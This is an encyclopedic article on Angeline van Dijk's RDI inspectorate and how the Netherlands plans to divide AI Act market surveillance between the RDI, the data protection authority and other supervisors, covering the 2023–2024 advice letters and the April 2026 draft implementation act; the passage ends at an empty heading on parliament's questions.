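# Angeline van Dijk and Dutch AI Act market surveillance at the RDI

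## Angeline van Dijk, the RDI and the supervisors the AI Act requires

Angeline van Dijk is Inspector-General of the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI), the Dutch inspectorate for digital infrastructure. The RDI is part of the economics ministry and supervises the radio spectrum, telecom networks, electronic equipment and cybersecurity. The Dutch government also wants it to supervise compliance with part of the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act binds companies directly in every member state, but each state has to name its own supervisors and give them powers. In the Netherlands, that takes an act of parliament. In 2023 and 2024, the RDI and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, sent the government three letters of advice on how to divide the work. The government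 published a draft of the implementation act in April 2026.

### From Agentschap Telecom to the RDI

Van Dijk became director and chief inspector of Agentschap Telecom, the RDI's predecessor, on 1 August 2019. CBS's *Verslag kennismakingsgesprek Agentschap Telecom* (2022), the national statistics office's minutes of an introductory meeting with her, gives this date but lists no earlier posts. John Derksen signed Agentschap Telecom's *Jaarplan Toezicht 2019* as acting chief inspector, and the covering letter to parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2019), is dated 4 February, so a January 2019 start for Van Dijk looks wrong. She uses "mr.", the Dutch title for a law graduate, before her name.

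The agency became the RDI on 1 January 2023. The minister's decision, in Staatscourant's *Besluit van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2022), also changed Van Dijk's title to inspector-general and set out five directorates, including three for supervising infrastructure, equipment and digital resilience. Van Dijk explained in KIVI's *New name for Agency Telecom per 1 January 2023* (2022) that digitalisation had brought new vulnerabilities and had changed the agency's task over the years. The inspectorate kept its old duties and planned closer supervision of networks and smart devices. In Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2024), the interior minister added her post to the top management group, the highest layer of the civil service, with effect from 1 January 2024.

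She was still in office in the first half of 2026. She signed a decision as inspector-general on 30 January, published in Staatscourant (2026), and the foreword to RDI's *Jaarbericht 2025*, the annual report that the state secretary sent to parliament on 17 June. There is no firm evidence of her tenure after that. 1848.nl's *Meerjarenplan Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI)* (2026), the letter of 26 October 2026 that presents the RDI's plan for 2027–2031, opens with the inspectorate's mission, which does not show who leads it now.

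### What the RDI supervises

In April 2020 the agency's remit was still fairly close to its old name. Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2020) lists the use of radio frequencies, telecom and IT networks, and the country's weighing and measuring instruments. By the time of her interview with Computable (2023), Van Dijk was describing three pillars that match the three supervisory directorates.

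Infrastructure covers frequency use and the laying of fibre networks. Digital resilience means the cybersecurity of organisations that others depend on. *RDI toetst beveiliging ChipSoft* (Bremmers, 2026) reported that the RDI opened an inquiry in July 2026 into the April ransomware attack on ChipSoft, which supplies patient-record software to hospitals. This pillar is about to grow a good deal because the Netherlands is turning the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive into national law. When Dutch IT Channel published *RDI deelt impact Cyberbeveiligingswet*, organisations had completed the RDI's online self-assessment 22,800 times, and 58% of them turned out to fall under the new rules.

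The equipment pillar covers whether products such as routers, solar inverters and charging points meet EU rules before and after they reach Dutch buyers. The RDI already uses AI in this work. It won a 2026 Dutch prize for innovation in supervision with a scanner that speeds up the search for security flaws in the built-in software of smart consumer devices, according to Dutch IT Channel's *RDI wint Toezichtprijs met slimme IoT-beveiligingsscanner*. Of the three pillars, this one matters most for the AI Act because the Act treats AI systems as products.

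Van Dijk told Computable that when a company does not comply, the RDI can start with a warning, then require an audit or issue a binding instruction, and finally impose a fine or an order backed by penalty payments.

A memo by ministry officials, Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering's *Jaarbericht Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur 2025* (2026), calls the RDI an independent supervisor, yet the state secretary presents its annual report to parliament. According to the explanatory notes to the government's rules for state inspectorates, in Staatscourant (2015), the minister's responsibility for these inspectorates is unlimited, and so is parliament's scrutiny of them through the minister. The AP is outside that hierarchy because EU data protection law forbids anyone to instruct it. For some uses of AI, the Act requires a supervisor with the AP's kind of independence.

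### How the RDI came to AI

Van Dijk was writing about AI before the Commission proposed a law on it, or soon after. In an early foreword for Agentschap Telecom, she listed AI alongside blockchain as a potentially disruptive development and concluded that supervisors had to detect and respond to problems faster. Her foreword to Agentschap Telecom's *Jaarbericht 2021* reported more cooperation and knowledge-sharing on AI. The RDI made AI one of five central themes in its plan for the year (RDI, 2024).

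The RDI did most of its early work through networks of supervisors. It chaired a European working group of authorities on AI. Since 2020 the group had been studying, with the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, how governments could develop legislation and supervision that make AI trustworthy. ONE Conference's *Angeline van Dijk*, an undated speaker's biography, adds that the RDI also chaired the Dutch working group on the supervision of algorithms. Computable's *RDI begint ai-lab om ontwikkelingen bij te benen* (2023) reported that the RDI signed an agreement with UNESCO on behalf of the European group in early October 2023. UNESCO had already drawn up a framework for using AI, with safeguards for human rights, safety and climate goals, and Computable described the partnership as help with the working group's own task.

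All of this gave the RDI contacts and a head start, but no legal power over AI. It also helps explain why a former telecom agency had a say in the design of Dutch AI supervision.

### Market surveillance

The AI Act applies to AI the system the EU already uses to police products, known as market surveillance. For most products, the manufacturer checks the product against the rules, sometimes with an outside testing body, declares that it conforms and attaches the CE mark. No official approves each item before sale. Public authorities then take samples, follow up complaints and incidents, and step in where the declaration proves false.

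For most systems in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, the developer assesses its own work without prior review by an outside body. Biometric systems are the main exception, but even they require outside review only in some cases. The Act therefore relies heavily on supervisors to check systems afterwards.

An authority can approach anyone in the chain of supply:

- The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. It carries most of the duties: risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.
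- The importer brings in a system from a provider outside the EU, and must first verify that the provider did the assessment and drew up the documentation.
- The distributor passes the system on and must check that the CE mark, the declaration and the instructions come with it.
- The deployer, which is the Act's word for a professional user such as an employer or a hospital, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs.

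These roles can shift. A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it takes on the provider's duties.

Importers deserve particular attention because the provider may be beyond a Dutch inspector's reach. The RDI has already met this problem with ordinary electronics. Its *Jaarbericht 2024* describes how the RDI, other market surveillance authorities and customs jointly appealed to the economics minister for common action against imports, often cheap ones, that break European rules and can cause interference or be unsafe.

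Under Article 79 of the AI Act, an authority that suspects a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights first evaluates it, and may demand the documentation and training data. It can get the source code only on a reasoned request and after testing based on the other material has proved insufficient. If the system breaks the rules, the authority orders the company to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it, within 15 working days at most. The company must make the correction everywhere in the EU where it supplied the system. If it does not, the authority can restrict or ban the system on its national market and must notify the Commission and the other member states, which normally have three months to object. If none objects, the measure counts as justified and the other member states have to take similar steps, so a decision by the RDI in Groningen can, in principle, keep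 a product off the whole EU market.

Data protection supervision examines how organisations use personal data. If a Dutch employer bought software to rank job applicants, the AP would ask the employer whether it had a legal basis for processing the applicants' data, whether it told them, and whether a person had a real part in the decision. A market surveillance authority would ask the software's maker how it had tested the ranking for errors and bias, and whether the documentation was in order. Either company could pass its inquiry while the other failed. Software that controls a water pump may involve no personal data, and then the AP would have no data protection rules to enforce.

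Authorities also owe complainants much less under the AI Act than under data protection law. A person whose data has been misused can lodge a complaint under data protection law and take the authority to court if it fails to handle the complaint. Anyone may complain to a market surveillance authority under the AI Act, but the authority uses the complaint as information for its surveillance work.

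### The Act's categories and their supervisors

The Act, in its 2024 text, sorts AI by the harm it may do, and the choice of supervisor partly follows from the category.

The AI Act bans a short list of practices, including social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition at work or in schools except for medical or safety reasons. National market surveillance authorities enforce the bans, and each member state chooses its own authority. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

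High-risk systems come in by two routes. Annex I lists EU product laws, for machinery, lifts, toys, radio equipment and medical devices among others. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess it. By default, the authority that already supervises the product also supervises the AI inside it. The state may depart from this, provided it ensures coordination. For the RDI the default has an immediate consequence: it supervises radio equipment, so AI in radio equipment would come to it even if nobody had ever thought of it as an AI supervisor. (For cars, aircraft and some other transport products the Act leaves nearly everything to the sector's own legislation.)

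Annex III lists eight areas of use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk and only does, for example, a narrow preparatory task, but not if it profiles people. Member states have the most freedom in choosing supervisors for these areas, with two limits. For AI that banks and insurers use in their financial services, the financial supervisor is the default. For law enforcement, migration, justice and elections, the state must appoint a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. An inspectorate under a minister would have trouble meeting those conditions, which strongly favours the AP in the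 Netherlands.

Transparency duties apply to some systems whether or not they are high-risk. Chatbot users must be able to know they are dealing with a machine, providers must mark synthetic images, sound and text in a machine-readable way, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. National market surveillance authorities also supervise these duties.

The European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose AI models, the large models on which other companies build their products. National authorities have no direct power over these models. When a high-risk system they supervise contains one, they may need the AI Office's help to get information from the model's developer.

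Besides market surveillance authorities, every state needs a single point of contact and a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the outside testing bodies. It must also list its fundamental rights authorities, such as equality bodies, which can demand the documentation of high-risk systems relevant to their work.

### The timetable

The Act takes effect in stages. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay several of them as part of a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus.

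| Rules | Date in the 2024 Act | Latest date in the November 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | No change |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Appointment of national supervisors | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 for machine-readable marking by systems already on the market |
| High-risk systems, Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
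| High-risk systems, Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission proposed the delay because the technical standards on how to meet the high-risk requirements were late, and so were many national authorities. Under its proposal, the high-risk rules would start after the Commission decided that the standards and other support were ready, and no later than the dates in the table.

These dates come from the proposal, and the binding ones are in the amending regulation as published in the Official Journal. Anyone with a system to sell should check them there, because the original date for Annex III has already passed.

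The delay to the rules for high-risk systems did not reduce the Dutch backlog on the AI Act's other rules. The government published its draft implementation act eight months after the deadline for appointing supervisors. By then the Act's bans had applied for fourteen months, and no Dutch authority yet had the Act's powers to enforce them.

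## The joint AP–RDI advice on who should supervise AI

The economics minister and the state secretary for digitalisation asked the RDI and the AP for joint advice on how to organise Dutch supervision of the AI Act. They chose the RDI because it chaired the working group on AI supervision, and the AP because it coordinates the supervision of algorithms. The two authorities replied in three letters: an outline on 7 November 2023, advice on Annex III and the prohibited practices on 16 May 2024, and advice on most of what remained on 7 November 2024. The PDF of the last letter, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur's *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (2024), contains all three. Van Dijk signed the first letter with the AP's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, and the last with its vice-chair, Monique Verdier.

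Other supervisors, 20 according to the RDI's press release on the second letter, had a large part in the work. In a series of workshops, they drew up a sheet for each category in Annex III with the considerations for each possible supervisor. The Inspectieraad, the council of the national inspectorates, and the AI chamber of the platform through which Dutch digital regulators cooperate then approved every letter. Their approval matters because the AP and the RDI were advising on their own future work, and the AP stood to gain most of it. It is reasonable evidence that the other inspectorates did not want the job, though they had little to lose by agreeing, since the design left their existing powers intact.

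### The outline of November 2023

The AP and the RDI sent the first letter, *1e (tussen)advies toezichtstructuur AI Verordening* (2023), while the EU was still negotiating the Act. The letter's "Annex II" is Annex I in the final text. They wanted to stay close to existing supervision because they expected that to make a complicated law easier to handle. This was simple for products, because the Netherlands already had five market surveillance authorities for them, and each could take on the AI in the products it already supervised.

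Supervision of Annex III was harder to assign because many of its uses, other than those in critical infrastructure, lay outside the five authorities' fields. The two authorities expected its eight areas to contain some 25 to 30 specific uses. One option was to give each area to the supervisor for that sector, so the Education Inspectorate would check AI in schools and the Labour Inspectorate would check AI in hiring. The other was to give the formal role to one authority with a broad remit, which would draw on the sector supervisors' knowledge.

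The AP and the RDI wanted to weigh this up area by area, but they had already noticed that some uses, for example in public services, had no natural sector supervisor. The Netherlands would therefore need a broad authority whatever it decided about schools or workplaces. Once such an authority exists, each additional supervisor has to justify building up the same skills again.

The AP and RDI also proposed dividing the work between them. The RDI would coordinate product supervision and build technical expertise. The AP would do the same for Annex III, with a focus on fundamental rights and public values. The authority with the formal power in each case would still take the lead.

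### Annex III and the prohibited practices

By May 2024 the supervisors had concluded that the AP should become the market surveillance authority for most of Annex III. The AP and the RDI began by considering what the work involves. The Labour Inspectorate knows workplaces and can see what a program that ranks job applicants does there. But the cause of a bad ranking may lie with a developer abroad, and a market surveillance authority must be able to act against the whole supply chain.

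The risks also cross sectors. An inspectorate usually protects particular rights in a particular setting, while the Act covers equal treatment, privacy and legal protection wherever someone uses the system. Developers often sell to several sectors, as Wolfsen pointed out when the RDI presented the advice, so a single authority would have a better overview. Each inspectorate would also need a wider mandate and its own AI specialists, which the state would have to pay for several times.

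These arguments are not equally strong. The Labour Inspectorate and the Health and Youth Care Inspectorate already do market surveillance for other products, so they have relevant experience. The AP had never done any. In the May letter, it acknowledged that product supervision works differently from data protection supervision and said it wanted to set up the new task as a separate, recognisable part of the organisation. It did have a directorate for algorithms and experience with software suppliers under data protection law. The case for the AP therefore rests mostly on overview and efficiency, since it takes fewer resources for one authority to learn to supervise these systems than for five to do so.

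The Act's independence requirement already made the AP the likely supervisor for law enforcement, migration and justice. In the table, the AFM is the Dutch financial markets authority, DNB the central bank and the ILT the transport and environment inspectorate.

| Annex III area | Sector supervisors involved | Proposed market surveillance authority |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | RDI | AP |
| Critical infrastructure | RDI, ILT | RDI or ILT |
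| Education | Education Inspectorate | AP |
| Employment | Labour Inspectorate | AP |
| Public benefits and services | Inspectorate for taxes, benefits and customs; Labour Inspectorate | AP |
| Credit scoring; pricing of health and life insurance | AFM, DNB | AFM and DNB for financial services, AP otherwise |
| Emergency calls | Health and Youth Care Inspectorate; Justice and Security Inspectorate | AP |
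| Law enforcement; migration and border control | Justice and Security Inspectorate | AP |
| Justice and democratic processes | None | AP |

The exception for finance follows the Act's default and avoids duplicate work. A bank that follows the financial rules counts as meeting some of the AI Act's requirements, so a separate AI supervisor would have to judge the same compliance again. The letters name both the AFM and DNB without dividing the work between them. The AFM (2026) has since objected to how the government's draft law divides it. The other exception is critical infrastructure, parts of which the RDI and the ILT already supervise.

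The AP would also enforce all eight prohibitions in the Act. Five concern biometrics, scraping facial images or predicting crime, and are close to high-risk uses that the AP would supervise anyway. The other three, on manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people and social scoring, have more in common with consumer law and the EU's rules for online platforms, which the consumer and competition authority, the ACM, enforces. The AP and the RDI still preferred to keep the bans together and have the AP coordinate closely with the ACM. In November 2024 they made an exception, advising that the AFM enforce the bans on manipulation and exploitation against financial institutions.

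They also advised the government to name the AP and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights as fundamental rights authorities. The AP would then have two roles under the AI Act besides its data protection work, and would have to keep them separate internally.

### AI in products and the bodies that test them

Most of the arguments for a central authority do not apply to products covered by Annex I. The inspectorate that checks lifts already knows the companies that make and import them and can take a lift off the market. If another authority supervised the AI, two inspectorates would have to check the same lift. Meuwese and Wolswinkel (2024), in *De Europese AI-verordening*, also expected the existing product authorities to keep a role for this reason, although they considered the AP the leading candidate overall. They note that the Netherlands had pressed during the negotiations for the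 Act to refer to market surveillance "authorities" in the plural, so the idea of dividing supervision was not new.

The AP and the RDI proposed to leave the products with these five:

- The food and consumer product safety authority (NVWA) has toys, gas appliances, and machines and protective equipment for consumers.
- The Labour Inspectorate has lifts, pressure equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres, and machines and protective equipment for professional use.
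- The Health and Youth Care Inspectorate has medical devices, including diagnostic tests.
- The ILT has recreational craft and cableways.
- The RDI has radio equipment.

Radio equipment is a small part of this, but the RDI would coordinate the group. Each authority would need to know enough to judge what AI does in the products it supervises. An authority that lacked deeper expertise, or could not acquire it efficiently, could call on the RDI. The RDI would also gather information for reports to the European Commission and raise problems that nobody else picked up.

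The RDI's most far-reaching task would be to take on AI systems that do not fit within one authority's domain, in consultation with the other authorities. In the letter's example, the AI in a machine for professional use fails and the result is unsafe food. The Labour Inspectorate supervises such machines, but the NVWA has an interest as well, and it is not yet clear which of them is responsible. The AP and the RDI asked for a law giving the RDI the power to take such cases, but they had not yet worked out whether it would enforce the rules alone or together with the other authorities.

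The RDI would have a similar fallback role in approving conformity assessment bodies, the outside organisations that test products before sale. Ministries and inspectorates already approve these bodies under the various product laws, and the AP and the RDI wanted to keep that arrangement. For example, a body that tests lifts would apply to its existing authority for approval to test the AI in them. The RDI would advise most of these authorities on AI. It would also handle applications from bodies that want approval under the AI Act alone or for several domains at once. The AP and the RDI called this a *bezemfunctie* ("broom function"), meaning that the RDI would handle whatever the other authorities do not cover.

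### Transparency and general-purpose models

The AP and the RDI preferred a single supervisor for the transparency duties over the same division, in which each authority would check the chatbots and deepfakes in its own field. Many of these systems, such as an image generator or a chatbot that answers citizens' questions for a municipality, are not high-risk or serve several fields. Even if each authority supervised its own field, the country would still need another to cover the remaining systems. The transparency duties also have a different purpose from the requirements for high-risk systems. They are meant to prevent deception and keep information trustworthy, while the high-risk requirements address dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights.

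They proposed the AP as supervisor, mainly because it would already have the broadest market surveillance role and the duties on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation are close to data protection law. The AFM and DNB would again cover financial institutions. But a single supervisor does not remove the overlap with other laws. A deepfake on a video platform may also concern the ACM and the Dutch media authority, and the AP would have to coordinate with both.

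The AP and the RDI argued that Dutch supervisors should study general-purpose models, even though the AI Office supervises them, because national authorities will supervise many of the systems that companies build on these models. If a recruitment tool built on a large language model discriminated, the AP would need to understand the model well enough to judge whether to order a correction to the tool, ask the AI Office to investigate the model, or both. There are also too many models for the AI Office to check them all, and some of the rules do not apply to open-source models. Harm may well show up first in a Dutch school or company, where national supervisors are closer.

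The AP and the RDI therefore wanted to coordinate building this expertise and share it with the other authorities, either jointly or by dividing the subjects between them. How much of it the Netherlands will need depends partly on how much supervision is done at EU level. Under the 2024 Act, the AI Office can already supervise a system if the same company makes both the system and the model. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the digital omnibus would centralise enforcement further.

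### A recall in nearly every secondary school

In a footnote, the AP and the RDI give the example of a high-risk AI system that nearly all Dutch secondary schools use to assess pupils' performance. The system turns out not to meet the Act's requirements and may discriminate. The market surveillance authority, which under the advice would be the AP, can tell the developer to recall and repair the system, and can restrict its sale and use until that is done, which means the schools have to assess their pupils without it.

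This is how the Act intends product supervision to work, but it could seriously disrupt schools, especially just before final exams. The Education Inspectorate would have a good idea of how much schools depend on the system and whether they could manage without it, but it would have no power under the Act over the developer. The AP would have that power but would know much less about the schools' needs. The two would also have little time to confer, because the Act allows at most 15 working days for corrections.

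The AP and the Education Inspectorate would also need to share information well before a recall. School inspectors may be the first to notice that the system gives some groups of pupils lower marks, and they need to be able to tell the AP. The AP needs to be able to tell them that it is investigating, even if the file contains trade secrets or personal data. EU law has some provisions for cooperation between market surveillance authorities and fundamental rights authorities, but the Inspectorate is neither and can probably rely on them only to a limited extent. The AP and the RDI therefore asked that the implementation act include a broad legal basis for sharing information, and that existing legal obstacles be removed where possible.

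They also asked for a legal basis for one multilateral cooperation agreement among all the supervisors, with bilateral agreements for pairs that often work together, such as the AP and the Education Inspectorate. The supervisors would use the multilateral agreement to settle when to inform each other about incidents, investigations and planned measures, how to handle overlapping powers, and how to interpret the Act's terms. They could also arrange to share staff, money and research facilities. Companies should get fewer duplicate requests for information as a result.

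In the school case, such an agreement would mean that the AP warned the inspectorate in time and the two planned the recall together, so that the discrimination stopped and teaching continued. It might not resolve a conflict between them. If the AP wanted the system out of use immediately and the inspectorate wanted to wait until after the exams, the AP would presumably decide, since only it would have the power to act under the AI Act. The letters contain no tie-breaking rule. The AP and the RDI wanted the supervisors to agree among themselves how to handle such differences, within the limits of each one's legal position.

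### Too many supervisors?

Under the advice, eight authorities would carry out market surveillance: the AP, the AFM, DNB and the five product authorities. The Education Inspectorate and other sector supervisors would continue to look at AI under their own laws. A company that sold one scoring system to banks and to employers could answer to both the AP and a financial supervisor. The two might interpret the same requirement differently, or each might assume the other was dealing with a problem.

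At the start of their final letter, the AP and the RDI said that supervisors should resolve the Act's complexity among themselves and not pass it on to the companies they supervise. In the accompanying press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Final opinion on supervision of AI* (2024), they said organisations could keep dealing with the supervisors they already knew.

That is true of a company that makes lifts, but less so of one that makes recruitment software, which may never have dealt with a product authority and would now meet the AP in an unfamiliar role. The promise also depends on the cooperation agreement and the legal basis for sharing information, neither of which existed when the AP and the RDI made it.

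Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, compare three ways a country could organise AI supervision. A new AI agency could attract specialists, but it might know too little about individual sectors and would take a long time to set up. Existing agencies know their sectors, but they may quarrel over mandates or take too narrow a view of AI. They think the most promising design is a "competence centre" inside an existing authority, where lawyers and computer scientists work on cases together, and they use Germany as their example.

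The Dutch design combines the second and third of these models. Existing authorities would hold the powers, and the AP and the RDI would serve as centres of expertise. The design therefore carries some risk of the disputes over mandates that Novelli and colleagues associate with existing agencies. They wrote before national authorities had any experience of enforcing the Act, so they based their comparison on reasoning about institutions rather than on results.

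A single AI authority would not remove the boundaries either. It would have to share supervision of every lift, toy and pacemaker containing AI with whoever supervised the rest of the product. The government also concluded in a letter to parliament, Tweede Kamer (2026), that AI cuts across so many sectors that many supervisors must work together. The AP would be responsible for most of Annex III, nearly all enforcement of the bans and most of the transparency duties, so the design is less fragmented than it might seem with eight authorities. The school case is a better test of the design than the number of authorities, because the AP and the inspectorate could get in each other's way there even while both did their jobs properly.

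### What the letters left open

The AP and the RDI attached conditions on money and staff to the whole design. They had not yet dealt with incident reports, reporting duties or the secretariat for cooperation between supervisors, and they did not yet propose a single point of contact. They also had not worked out how the AP could supervise AI in the courts without affecting judges' independence. They warned that the Act defines critical infrastructure differently from other EU laws on the subject, so the high-risk requirements would not cover some of what the Netherlands normally treats as critical.

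The AP and the RDI wanted to run a national secretariat together to prepare the Dutch contribution to the European AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the Act. They could not complete their advice on this because it was still unclear how the Board and its subgroups would work.

The AP and the RDI asked the ministers to give priority to three things: appointing the market surveillance authorities, especially for the bans; creating the legal basis for cooperation and information sharing; and identifying the fundamental rights authorities that same month. A provisional list of these rights authorities followed twelve days later. Eerste Kamer's *Lijst met vastgestelde autoriteiten ter bescherming van de grondrechten* (2024) names the Institute for Human Rights and the AP, as the letters advised, and adds several judicial bodies. The other two requests had to wait for the implementation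 act.

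## The RDI's tasks in the Dutch draft law and the regulatory sandbox

The government responded to the advice on 20 April 2026, seventeen months after the last letter. State secretary W.J.M. Aerdts explained the plan to parliament in the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie* (2026) and opened a draft of the implementation act to public consultation for six weeks. Aerdts wrote that the government had largely adopted the advice.

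The plan has ten market surveillance authorities. The government kept the eight in the advice and added two for AI in the courts: the procurator general at the Supreme Court and the president of the Council of State's administrative law division. Some summaries still give the old number, including *Decentralised supervision and coordinated enforcement*, an overview by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, which counts eight authorities but lists all ten.

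The draft act, *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, never mentions the RDI. It gives the RDI's tasks to the Minister of Economic Affairs, and only Aerdts's letter specifies that the RDI would carry them out. The minister would appoint the inspectors by a decision in the government gazette. Giving the tasks to the minister fits the RDI's position as part of the ministry, but a minister could presumably move the work to another service without changing the law. For medical devices, the draft designates the inspector-general of the Health and Youth Care Inspectorate by title, which it does not do for Van Dijk's office.

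### What the RDI would do

The RDI would be the single point of contact, a role the advice had left open. The Commission, companies and the public could ask it questions about AI supervision. The role would not give it extra authority to decide those questions, so a complaint about recruitment software would still go to the AP.

The RDI and the AP would coordinate national supervision together and help keep the Act's application consistent across the EU. They would also support the other authorities with knowledge and technical facilities, which they could build and lend out. All the authorities would have to sign a cooperation protocol, with agreements on interpreting the Act's terms in the same way. But the draft does not let either coordinator overrule another authority. If the Labour Inspectorate and the NVWA disagreed about what counts as a safety component, the RDI could bring them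 together and try to persuade them.

The AP and the RDI had asked for a legal basis for sharing information, and the draft provides one. The authorities under the Act could immediately share the information they need for their AI work. Exchanges with other inspectorates would wait for a ministerial regulation that names the bodies on both sides. Until then, the Education Inspectorate and the AP would lack this legal basis in a case like the recall of the school system.

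For AI in radio equipment, the draft amends the Telecommunications Act, under which the RDI already supervises these products. Under the amended act, breaches of the high-risk requirements would carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The RDI would also help approve conformity assessment bodies. The ministers who approve these bodies under the product laws would also approve them for AI, so the Minister of Economic Affairs would remain responsible for radio equipment. The same minister would approve bodies that test biometric systems, and RDI staff would assess the applications. Biometrics is the only area of Annex III that needs such bodies, so this arrangement covers applicants who want approval under the AI Act alone. Under the Act, the market surveillance authority itself reviews biometric systems meant for the police or the migration and asylum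 authorities. The draft has no special arrangement for bodies that want approval in several product fields at once, although the advice would have sent their applications to the RDI.

The draft also leaves out the most far-reaching power in the advice, which would let the RDI take on AI systems that fit no single authority's domain. In the advice's example of a failing machine that makes food unsafe, the Labour Inspectorate and the NVWA would have to decide between them who acts. The RDI could coordinate and lend them expertise, but it could not take the case.

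### An AI system in the electricity network

Annex III covers AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, in road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The draft designates both the Minister of Economic Affairs and the Minister of Infrastructure for this whole area and leaves the division between them to a later ministerial regulation. Aerdts's letter specifies only "RDI or ILT", depending on the domain. NVB, the Dutch banking association, pointed out in its consultation response that, according to the explanatory memorandum itself, the areas are not always clearly delimited.

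The expected division follows the work the two inspectorates already do. The RDI would supervise most of digital infrastructure, gas, heating and electricity, and the ILT most of road traffic and water.

An AI system that monitors a grid operator's transformers and disconnects one before it overheats and catches fire is a safety component because it protects people and equipment. A program that forecasts demand for electricity trading would not be one. The Act's recitals also exclude AI that serves only cybersecurity.

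Besides assessing the system, the maker would have to register it at national level. The draft's article on this register contains only a heading and the letters "PM", which Dutch drafters use for text they still have to write.

The grid operator would have a deployer's usual duties, except that it would not have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, because the Act exempts critical infrastructure from that duty. Organisations that do have to make this assessment must do so from December 2027, and the AP has urged them to prepare now (Monterie, 2026, *AP waarschuwt*).

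Suppose the system starts disconnecting healthy transformers and streets lose power. If the regulation assigns the electricity sector to the RDI, its inspectors could investigate under the Act's market surveillance rules. The draft would let them obtain a copy of the system under a false identity, provided they recorded afterwards why this was necessary. They could also charge the maker for the investigation, on top of any fine or order to correct the system.

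The RDI already supervises the cybersecurity of the energy companies that would use these AI systems. RDI (2024) lists the production, storage, transmission and distribution of electricity and gas among the activities the inspectorate supervises, and it investigates after incidents and reports. The AI Act would let the same inspectorate also act against the maker of a faulty system, which is a good argument for making it responsible for supervising AI in the electricity sector.

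If the maker also sells its software to a drinking water company to protect the pumps, the ILT would probably supervise that use. Two inspectorates could then examine largely the same software and technical file, and the draft does not determine which would lead. They would have to settle that in their protocol.

### Infrastructure outside the high-risk rules

The AP and the RDI warned about the AI Act's definition of critical infrastructure, comparing it with NIS2 and the CER directive. The CER directive requires essential organisations to withstand disruptions such as sabotage and natural disasters.

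These laws define critical infrastructure in much the same way but differ in the sectors they cover. The Dutch bill to implement the CER directive (Staten-Generaal, 2026) defines it as the facilities, equipment, networks and systems needed to provide an essential service, and the AI Act refers to the directive's own definition. However, Annex III of the AI Act makes AI in critical infrastructure high-risk only in the few sectors it names, while the CER directive also covers oil, hydrogen, waste water, health care and food distribution, among others.

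An AI system that closes a valve when the pressure in a gas pipeline rises too far falls under Annex III, but the same system on an oil pipeline does not. The RDI would notice this difference in its own work, because it also supervises the cybersecurity of oil storage and transport. The oil pipeline system could still be high-risk under Annex I, for example as part of pressure equipment. If it were not, the RDI could ask the pipeline company about its cybersecurity but would have no high-risk requirements to enforce against the maker of the AI.

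The draft does not close this gap. According to Conventus Law, a legal news site, the government wanted a "pure and low-burden" implementation and added no national requirements. An extension of Annex III would have to come from the EU.

### Where the draft departs from the advice

| Subject | Advice of 2023–2024 | Government's plan of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most of Annex III | AP | AP |
| Critical infrastructure | RDI or ILT | RDI and ILT, with the division left to a ministerial regulation |
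| AI in products | The five existing authorities | The same five |
| AI in the courts | AP, with judicial independence still to be worked out | Procurator general at the Supreme Court; president of the Council of State's administrative law division |
| Single point of contact | No proposal | RDI |
| Systems that fit no single domain | A power for the RDI to take them on | No such power |
| AI supervision within the AP | A separate, recognisable part of the organisation | A separate part, with a board member whose consent is required |

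The change for the courts solves a problem the AP and the RDI had left open. An outside regulator that inspected judges' software could come close to inspecting their judgments, so the government gave the task to two offices within the judicial system. They would have far fewer powers than the other authorities because the draft's enforcement chapter, which includes the fines, would not apply to them. Anyone who believed a court's use of AI had broken the Act could ask the procurator general to bring the matter before the Supreme Court, unless the complaint was about the content of a ruling.

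The AP had offered to keep AI supervision separate from its data protection work, and the government made this separation much stricter. One board member other than the chair would be responsible for AI, and decisions under the implementation act would be valid only if that member had voted for them. The AP would also have to separate its AI staff from its other staff, except for support services. Aerdts's letter describes the two kinds of supervision as equal in rank. The government apparently wanted to prevent data protection from dominating the AP's work on AI.

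The minister could also issue policy rules on how the AP handles the sandbox and cooperation with other authorities. The draft makes an exception for systems for which the Act requires special independence, such as those for the police and migration authorities.

The letter and the draft differ on who supervises financial institutions. The letter assigns supervision of their transparency duties to the AFM and DNB, while the draft assigns it to the AP and the AFM. For two of the prohibited practices, the letter names only the AFM, while the draft adds DNB. This may just be a drafting error, but banks would need to know which version is right.

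### Parliament's questions

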